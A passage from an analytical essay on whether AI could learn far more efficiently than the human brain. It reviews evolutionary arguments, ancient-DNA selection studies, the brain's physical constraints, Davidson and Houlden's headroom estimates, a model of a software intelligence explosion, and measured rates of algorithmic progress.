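| Worden, whole body | About 3 | About 90 kilobytes |
| MacKay, with sexual reproduction | Up to 10,000 | Up to 300 megabytes |

MacKay's figure is an upper limit that real populations can't have come near. It assumes that the effects of all variants simply add up, and that genes alone determine which half of each generation fails to reproduce. In real populations, many deaths are due to chance, and selection also has to remove harmful new mutations. But his model shows that the low estimates depend on assumptions about how selection works, so they do not prove that human brains have changed little.

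Anatomy gives some support to the low estimates. Gwern notes that researchers have failed to find major new mutations that explain human intelligence, and that the human brain increasingly looks like a scaled-up primate brain. A few kilobytes of genetic information could be enough to make a brain grow larger and for longer. If human brains evolved mostly this way, selection has acted on very few designs for a brain capable of language or mathematics.

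Shortage of time is a good reason to doubt that the specifically human parts of the brain are near their best, but a poor reason to doubt the basic way that synapses learn, which is far older than apes. Small animals often breed at least once a year, so this learning rule has been under selection for hundreds of millions of generations. Even at Kimura's slow rate, selection could have added about 1e8 bits of genetic information since the first complex animals appeared.

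### Recent selection in ancient DNA

If the brain had reached its best design long ago, genes that affect thinking should no longer be changing in any consistent direction. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, looked for such changes in 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They tested whether each gene variant had become steadily more or less common across times and places, beyond what migration and mixing between populations would explain.

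The researchers also used polygenic scores, which add up thousands of genetic variants, each weighted by its association with a trait in people today. The score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. They found no trend in the score for brain volume.

The 0.74 figure is in standard deviations of the score, not of intelligence. Such scores explain perhaps 5 to 10% of the differences in test results between people today, so a rise of 0.74 would predict a gain of only about 2.5 to 3.5 IQ points. The score misses most of the relevant variants, however, so it can't show how large the full genetic change was.

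*How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* explains how polygenic scores have misled researchers before. If two populations differ in a trait for environmental reasons, a study can mistake any variant that is more common in one of them for a cause, and the resulting score will show genetic differences that do not exist. When Akbari and colleagues corrected for population structure in their own data, an apparently overwhelming trend in height disappeared, but the trend in schooling remained. The schooling trend also appeared when they used associations measured in East Asia, where the same population structure could not have produced it.

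Comparing siblings is another safeguard, because they share their ancestry. The trend in schooling remained with scores from such studies, but the evidence was much weaker. Other research has found that as little as a quarter to a third of what a schooling score explains comes directly from a person's own genes. The rest reflects things such as the homes parents provide.

Published criticism has mostly concerned how people use the findings. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) objects to writers who cite them as evidence that genes explain differences in average test scores between racial groups, and argues that the controls geneticists have developed are evidence against that claim. Akbari and colleagues themselves warn that nobody could have measured schooling or test scores in societies without writing, so selection must have acted on something else. The variants that raise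 these scores also tend to lower the risk of traits linked to diabetes, and selection might have acted on those traits.

The results are consistent with a population that was still adapting, but also with one whose best design had changed when farming began. They cover only the last few hundred generations. According to The Debrief, David Reich, one of the study's leaders, considers the period from 1 to 2 million years ago the most important in human evolution, but ancient DNA does not reach that far back.

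### The first species to build a civilisation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people are probably closer to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation than to the most intelligent species possible. Selection needs thousands of generations to make a species much cleverer, whereas people went from the first farms to computers in fewer than 500. A species that became just clever enough to start a technological civilisation would therefore do so before selection could make it much cleverer.

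One difficulty is that human brains reached roughly their present size about 300,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed. If people were already clever enough for civilisation, its start must have depended on something else, such as climate or accumulated knowledge. Selection also did not make brains bigger in the more than 11,000 generations between then and the start of farming. Perhaps the extra food a bigger brain needs and the added danger in childbirth cancelled out its benefits.

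That would explain why brains stopped growing even if a better brain were possible. Bostrom's argument removes one reason to expect a limit near the human level, since our success does not require us to be near any limit. We can't infer from it how far away the limit is.

### Slow signals, separate synapses and local learning

Davidson and Houlden list three physical constraints on how a brain can learn. One is that signals are slow. Cannell says signals travel along nerve fibres at up to about 100 metres a second and neurons fire up to about 1,000 times a second, both roughly a million times slower than a computer chip. People can recognise an object in about 150 milliseconds, and each neuron takes around 10 milliseconds to respond, so the signal can pass through only about 15 neurons in a row. GPT-3 passes every token through 96 layers. A brain can make up for this by thinking for longer,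 but its fast judgements have to use methods with few sequential steps.

Cannell argues that the brain's slowness is a sensible way to save energy. He estimates that a brain running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. A data centre can supply that much power, so its designers can choose speed over saving energy. Greater speed shortens the time that learning takes, but it improves training efficiency only if it makes better methods possible.

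Another constraint is that a brain cannot use the same synapse in two places. Many AI models reuse their parameters, as convolutional networks do with their filters, which is called weight sharing. Suppose a network detects edges at 10,000 positions in an image, using 25 parameters at each position. If the positions share parameters, the network has only 25 to learn, and every image provides 10,000 examples to learn them from. Otherwise it has 250,000 to learn, and each detector learns only from its own patch of the image. People partly avoid this problem by moving their eyes, which brings different objects to the same part of the retina.

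The remaining constraint is that a synapse can respond only to what reaches it, such as the activity of the two neurons it connects and chemicals in the surrounding fluid. AI models learn by backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed. A synapse has no obvious way to get that information. If a brain changed a million synapses at random and kept the changes whenever the result improved, it would need roughly a million attempts to get as much information about which way to adjust them as backpropagation provides in one. Brains presumably use a much better method, but nobody knows what it is.

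### Does AI already have the better learning rule?

Researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, starting with Donald Hebb's in 1949. Gwern points out that they all perform worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well. When Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several in 2018, the rules did well on handwritten digits but fell far behind backpropagation on large collections of photographs. Hinton has suggested that GPT-4 may have a much better learning algorithm than people do.

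If Hinton is right, evolution did not find the best learning rule, and a machine could improve on the brain by combining backpropagation with whatever else makes people efficient. But the failure of the known rules is weak evidence about the brain's actual rule, which may not be among them. Researchers also test these rules on networks and chips that engineers developed with backpropagation in mind. And people learn language from about 100,000 times fewer words than AI models, which would be surprising if the brain's learning rule were much worse than backpropagation and nothing else made up for it.

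The comparison is also evidence against large gains from escaping the brain's constraints. AI models already have fast signals, shared weights and a learning rule that uses information from the whole network, yet on the central estimates they take about 3,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in thirty years. These features are therefore not enough to make a learner efficient. They would make AI more efficient than the brain only if they still helped once a model had the brain's other advantages.

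The brain's advantages might depend on its constraints, since its circuits and its learning method evolved together. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and add that AI chips have limits of their own, such as how quickly they can fetch data from memory.

### Three factors with little evidence behind them

Davidson and Houlden guess that relaxing the brain's physical constraints would improve training efficiency 3- to 100-fold. They also allow 3- to 30-fold for fundamentally better learning algorithms and 3- to 10-fold for better coordination. The three factors multiply to between 27 and 30,000, or about 1.4 to 4.5 orders of magnitude.

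Davidson and Houlden say that the first two are hard to know and that either could plausibly exceed the top of its range. They do not derive any of the three from measurements. They also warn that their list may count some gains twice. For example, a learning rule that uses information from the whole network is both an escape from a physical constraint and a better algorithm.

The case for better learning algorithms than the brain's is that evolution is blind and that the genome's small size limits how complicated an inherited learning method can be. AI could write a far longer method, but it is unclear whether length is what limits learning methods. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a program that trains GPT-2 in about 1,000 lines of code, which is thousands of times shorter than the genome. If the best methods engineers know are this short, raising the limit may not help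 much. Evolution's blindness is the stronger reason, because an engineer, unlike evolution, can work backwards from a goal and replace a whole design at once.

The coordination factor applies to teams. Griffiths observes that people can't copy the contents of one brain into another, and sees teaching, language and writing as ways of coping with that. Copies of an AI model could exchange their internal states directly. How much a group of researchers could gain from this depends on how much effort they now lose to explaining things and misunderstanding each other. If they lose two-thirds of it, perfect communication would triple their productivity. For a tenfold gain, they would have to be losing nine-tenths. Direct sharing might also lead to ideas that conversation never would, but nobody has measured that.

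Better coordination would not make any single learner more efficient, so it fits awkwardly into an estimate of how much skill a given amount of training can produce. Developers can also already copy AI models, so the first AI systems able to take over AI research will have part of the advantage of better coordination from the start, and only the rest would be a later improvement.

The lower ends of the other two ranges are easier to defend. Bird neurons and the giraffe's nerve show that evolution leaves room for improvement, and a threefold gain would not be surprising. Nothing comparable supports a factor of 30 or 100. To measure the effect of the constraints directly, researchers would have to run the brain's learning method in software with and without them, which they can't do until they know what the method is.

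## What the room above human efficiency means for AI progress

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on the brain and guess a range for the gain from each. The table gives each range both as a multiplier and in orders of magnitude, because multiplying gains is the same as adding their orders of magnitude. A factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude. The last column shows how much each gain contributes to the variance of the total, a measure of its uncertainty. This calculation assumes that the gains are independent and that every point in a range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale.

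| Improvement on the brain | Gain | Orders of magnitude | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More experience for its size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | 67% |
| Only relevant material | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | 1% |
| Better material | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 17% |
| No biological constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | 9% |
| More of what makes some people cleverer | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | 1% |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 4% |
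| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | 1% |
| Total | | 4 to 14 | 100% |

Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the total from 14 orders of magnitude to 10, because 14 seems extremely high to them and some of the gains may overlap. They originally miscalculated the sum of the upper ends as 12. After a reader pointed out the error in the paper's online discussion, Davidson corrected the sum but kept the cut-off at 10. They expect AI to need 2 to 6 orders of magnitude just to reach the brain's efficiency, so the full distance to the effective limit, past which better software can't get more out of the same computation, is 6 to 16. Davidson and colleagues had put it at 9 to 17 in their February 2025 note.

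If the seven guesses are independent, the extremes are very unlikely, since a total of 14 requires every factor to be at the top of its range. The variance of a flat range is its width squared, divided by 12. The experience factor is 4 orders of magnitude wide and contributes 1.33, while the other six together contribute 0.67. The total is therefore centred on 9, with a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. About 98% of the probability lies between 6 and 12. The cut-off at 10 removes roughly a quarter of the probability.

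Two-thirds of the variance comes from the experience factor, which is smaller if brains learn more from each data point than language models do. If that factor ranges from 10 to 300 instead of 10 to 100,000, the centre of the total drops to 7.75 and the standard deviation to 0.9. Also leaving out coordination, which helps a team rather than a single learner, lowers the centre to 7, which happens to be the middle of the reduced range of 4 to 10.

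### Overlaps and shared errors

Overlaps make the true total smaller than the sum. For example, a learner that already has excellent lessons may gain less from having more of them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in AI, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to do equally well. The separate gains multiplied together implied that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the measured figure was 7.9.

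On a logarithmic scale, a third of the expected gain had disappeared. If the same share of the combined gain from the seven factors disappeared, the centre would fall from 9 to 6. This calculation is only illustrative. The experiment combined small changes to AI models, and changes as different as better lessons and faster signals may overlap less. But some loss still seems more likely than none.

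The guesses also all come from Davidson and the people he consulted, and if they were too optimistic about one factor, they were probably too optimistic about others. They could also have been too pessimistic, so very low and very high totals are both more likely. In the most extreme case, where all seven factors are at the same point in their ranges, the total is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 14, and its standard deviation doubles to 2.9.

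### Is the range arbitrary?

In the discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one reader asked why better data could make learning 300 times as efficient but not 3,000 or 3 million times. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Davidson replied that he had asked people to name possible improvements and guess their size, and that others had reviewed the guesses. He called the range for better learning algorithms especially ungrounded because it covers every improvement not listed elsewhere. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper allows, and thought a week of research and interviews could improve the estimates substantially.

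The objection is stronger against the upper ends of the ranges than against the lower ends. Trials have found two- to threefold gains from better teaching, and differences between people suggest a further gain of about the same size. There is therefore some evidence for the first order of magnitude of improvement, but no comparable evidence for or against the ninth.

Another reader thought the high end was not so extreme, since the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that early transistors were much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas these gains start from the brain. For comparison, he pointed to energy use, where a conventional computer at the Landauer limit could do about 3e19 FLOP per joule, nearly six orders of magnitude more than the brain. So a biological design can be far below the physical limit, though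 the room for better learning might be much larger or smaller.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge one reason for doubt, that nobody has seen software gains this large. The best-documented example is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2. But that is a downward gain, meaning less computation for the same skill, while the headroom consists of upward gains, meaning more skill from the same computation. When a reader pointed this out, Davidson agreed that it weakened the argument and said he knew of no data on upward gains. Researchers could collect some by training the best model they can with the amount of computation originally used for GPT-2, then estimating how much computation 2019 methods would have needed to match it.

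### A model of AI improving its own software

The room for AI to learn more efficiently than humans matters most in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without any new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI that can do AI research develops better AI, which is then better at the research. The improvements could come from new network designs, training methods or data.

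Davidson and Houlden simulate this loop, starting when AI takes over all the research at an AI company. They suppose that the company replaces each person with 30 AI systems, each as capable as a human researcher but thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much thought. They expect software to improve only 2 to 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a central guess of 8, because the company would have no more chips for experiments than before and many of the AI researchers would duplicate one another's work.

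Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The time that each doubling takes follows this rule:

next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. The other number, p, measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress. At the central value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.23 times as fast (2^0.3).

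Davidson and Houlden model the effective limit by subtracting the same amount from r every time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the limit. The table uses their central case, in which r starts at 1.2.

| Share of the distance to the limit covered | r | Next doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 3% quicker |
| One-sixth | 1.0 | Equally quick |
| Half | 0.6 | 15% slower |
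| Three-quarters | 0.3 | 62% slower |
| Nine-tenths | 0.12 | 4.6 times as long |

In this case, progress stops accelerating after a sixth of the distance, which is a little under 2 orders of magnitude if the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. If r starts at 3.6, the top of their range, acceleration continues for 72% of the distance. If it starts at 0.4, the bottom, progress slows down from the beginning. The steady decline is a simplification, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit if large improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

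The headroom also affects the starting value of r. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 4 to allow for smarter AI and for improvements made after the main stage of training, then lower it to 1.7 because the supply of chips would be fixed. They also assume that software is 10 orders of magnitude from the limit and will cover 3 of them by 2030, so they reduce the 1.7 by three-tenths, to 1.2. If the limit were only 5 orders of magnitude away, the same steps would give about 0.7, and progress would not accelerate.

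### Three years of progress in one, or ten

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. They count a tenfold rise in effective compute (computation multiplied by the gains from better software) as one year of progress, which is roughly the recent rate. About three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and about three more between ChatGPT and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

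| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The distance to the limit has little effect on the chance of three years' progress, because even the shortest distance in the simulation allows six years of progress, but it strongly affects the chance of ten years' progress. When Davidson raised the upper bound on the headroom above the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of three years' progress hardly changed, while the chance of ten years' progress rose by about 10 percentage points.

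If AI could never learn more efficiently than the human brain, its efficiency could improve by only 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. By the same conversion, better software could not supply ten years' worth of progress, but it could supply three years' worth if the gap between AI and the brain was still at least three orders of magnitude when AI took over the research. On the central estimates, the gap was about three and a half orders of magnitude in 2026. A short burst of very fast progress could therefore still happen even if AI could not surpass the brain's efficiency.

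Starting the simulation earlier, with AI speeding up research gradually over five years, raises the ten-year result to 32% and leaves the three-year result at 59%. Davidson and Houlden think this is probably because they also had to start with a higher r and a more distant limit. They say readers should take at most one significant figure of any of these results seriously.

One reader objected to treating software as a single quantity. More efficient training, more efficient running and better choices of experiment are different things, and a method that works at one scale may fail at ten or a hundred times that scale. Another pointed out that much recent progress came from training on text that people had already put on the internet, a gain that AI researchers can't repeat. Davidson agreed that the treatment of data was one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking about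 intelligence explosions.

### Cannell's case for a slower takeoff

Cannell expects a slower takeoff (the rise of AI from human ability to far beyond it) because he thinks the brain is near the practical limits of energy efficiency, so matching it would use up most of the room for improvement. If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of those limits, he reasons, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after AI matched people, and an intelligence explosion might make that progress happen much faster.

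That argument is about chips, while Davidson and Houlden's explosion happens on chips that don't improve. Cannell's figures also allow for a sudden gain from software. He estimates that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 graphics chips in a month, for around $1 million. Leading developers now spend far more than this, so learning those secrets would bring a large jump in efficiency, up to the human level.

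Progress would slow after that jump only if the brain's learning method were also near its limit, and Cannell's evidence for that is weak. His conclusion is a reasonable forecast for hardware and could also be right about software.

### How fast software has improved so far

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling about every 8 months. That gain of 4.3 orders of magnitude is just above the bottom of the range for headroom. At the same rate, a gain of 9 orders of magnitude would take 20 years.

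Gundlach and colleagues found that much of this gain appears only in large training runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, and included estimates for other improvements. This gave a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. For a training run of 1e16 FLOP, the total gain might be no more than 20-fold.

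The measured rate of progress also depends on the method researchers compare with. Suppose developers train ever larger Transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer of the same date stays at about twofold.

This is a problem for forecasts of a software explosion, because training runs could not keep growing on a fixed stock of chips. Writing for Forethought in September 2026, Davidson suggested that software progress might be half as fast if the computation used in training stayed constant. That would halve r from its central value of 1.2 to 0.6, well below the 1 needed for acceleration. Davidson thought this could very plausibly prevent an explosion. But he and Houlden had already lowered r once for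 fixed hardware, so halving it again may count part of the effect twice.

By November Davidson was less worried. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he accepts that the effect counts against an explosion but argues that the size of the effect depends on how companies measure progress. He guesses that they measure it every few months. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is only about 1.5-fold in three months. Over such a short time, little of the measured gain would come from growing scale. The argument is sensible, but it depends on a guess about what companies do internally. Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

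AI progress is much faster by some measures. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

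That is the cost of running a model, not of training one, and cheaper chips and stronger competition also lower it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3-fold to more efficient algorithms. But completed tasks may not be getting cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices for models of the same quality fell about twofold a year over 2025 to 2026, but that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to cancel out the lower price per token.

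At the other extreme, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the training computation needed to match an earlier model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Developers who are catching up can train on an earlier model's answers, so this rate probably overstates how quickly methods improve at the frontier.

| Measure | Improvement per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
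|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, 2012 to 2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8-fold | 0.45 |
| The same, rebuilt from known improvements (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1-fold | 0.3 |
| Training computation to match an earlier model (*Catch up algorithmic progress*) | 16- to 60-fold | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Cost of a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 1.1 |
| Part of the price fall due to algorithms (*The Price of Progress*) | 3-fold | 0.5 |
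| Price at constant quality (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | 0.3 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to the headroom question because they measure how much computation it takes to train a model. They suggest that 9 orders of magnitude of progress would take two or three decades at past rates. An explosion that achieved most of that progress within a year would have to be more than ten times as fast as anything in those records, without any growth in computation.

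### Does AI need to learn as efficiently as people?

AI can surpass people at some kinds of work while learning much less efficiently. In 2026, AI systems proved major open results in mathematics after training on far more text than any mathematician could read. Mathematics suits systems that need a lot of data because a computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on as many problems as its developers can afford. Much of AI research also gives quick, measurable results, such as whether a change to a small model lowers its error.

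In his September essay for Forethought, Davidson expects AI to match human researchers before it matches their sample efficiency. He counts AI as matching them when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human staff. At that point, he expects the AI systems to be far more numerous, faster and more knowledgeable than people, but still to need much more data to learn anything new. People and AI systems working together might then make perhaps ten times as much progress as people alone, because each would make up for the other's weaknesses.

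AI does not need to match the brain's efficiency before it can speed up its own development. Better sample efficiency matters most for tasks where data is scarce and answers are slow to arrive.

### Methods that nobody has written about

One such task is learning methods that AI has just invented. Current models learned about the Transformer from a large amount of human writing, and no such material will exist for whatever replaces it. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". An AI system could match human researchers on methods it learned about from people, invent something better, and then fall below them because it doesn't understand its own invention well enough. Davidson compares this with general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

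A person might learn the new method from one good paper, but a model with poor sample efficiency needs a large and varied collection of examples. AI would have to write all of these and add them to the next model's training data. New programming languages and ways of organising research would cause the same problem. A company could avoid unfamiliar methods, but then it would miss some of the best ones.

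Davidson argues that the lack of written material would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. Once AI learns as efficiently as people, a short write-up is enough and the delay disappears. He would be surprised if all the data shortages together made an explosion take more than twice as long.

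The argument depends on the time needed to produce and learn from a new body of examples shrinking as the improvements get faster. If that time stayed fixed at two months, the three improvements would take 14, 8 and 5 months, and no later one could take less than two. On a fixed stock of chips, the time falls only if AI gets better at writing such examples or needs fewer of them. Both are plausible, and companies would have a strong incentive to work on them, but this dependence makes sample efficiency more important to the speed of an intelligence explosion than a constant 50% delay would suggest.

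Sample efficiency would matter again when AI moved on to other jobs. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That is about 100 times what a person needs to learn a job that takes three years. An AI that needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person would require four months of recordings from 9,000 people, which is feasible for many common jobs. One that needed 100,000 times as much would require recordings from 900,000 people, more than work in many occupations.
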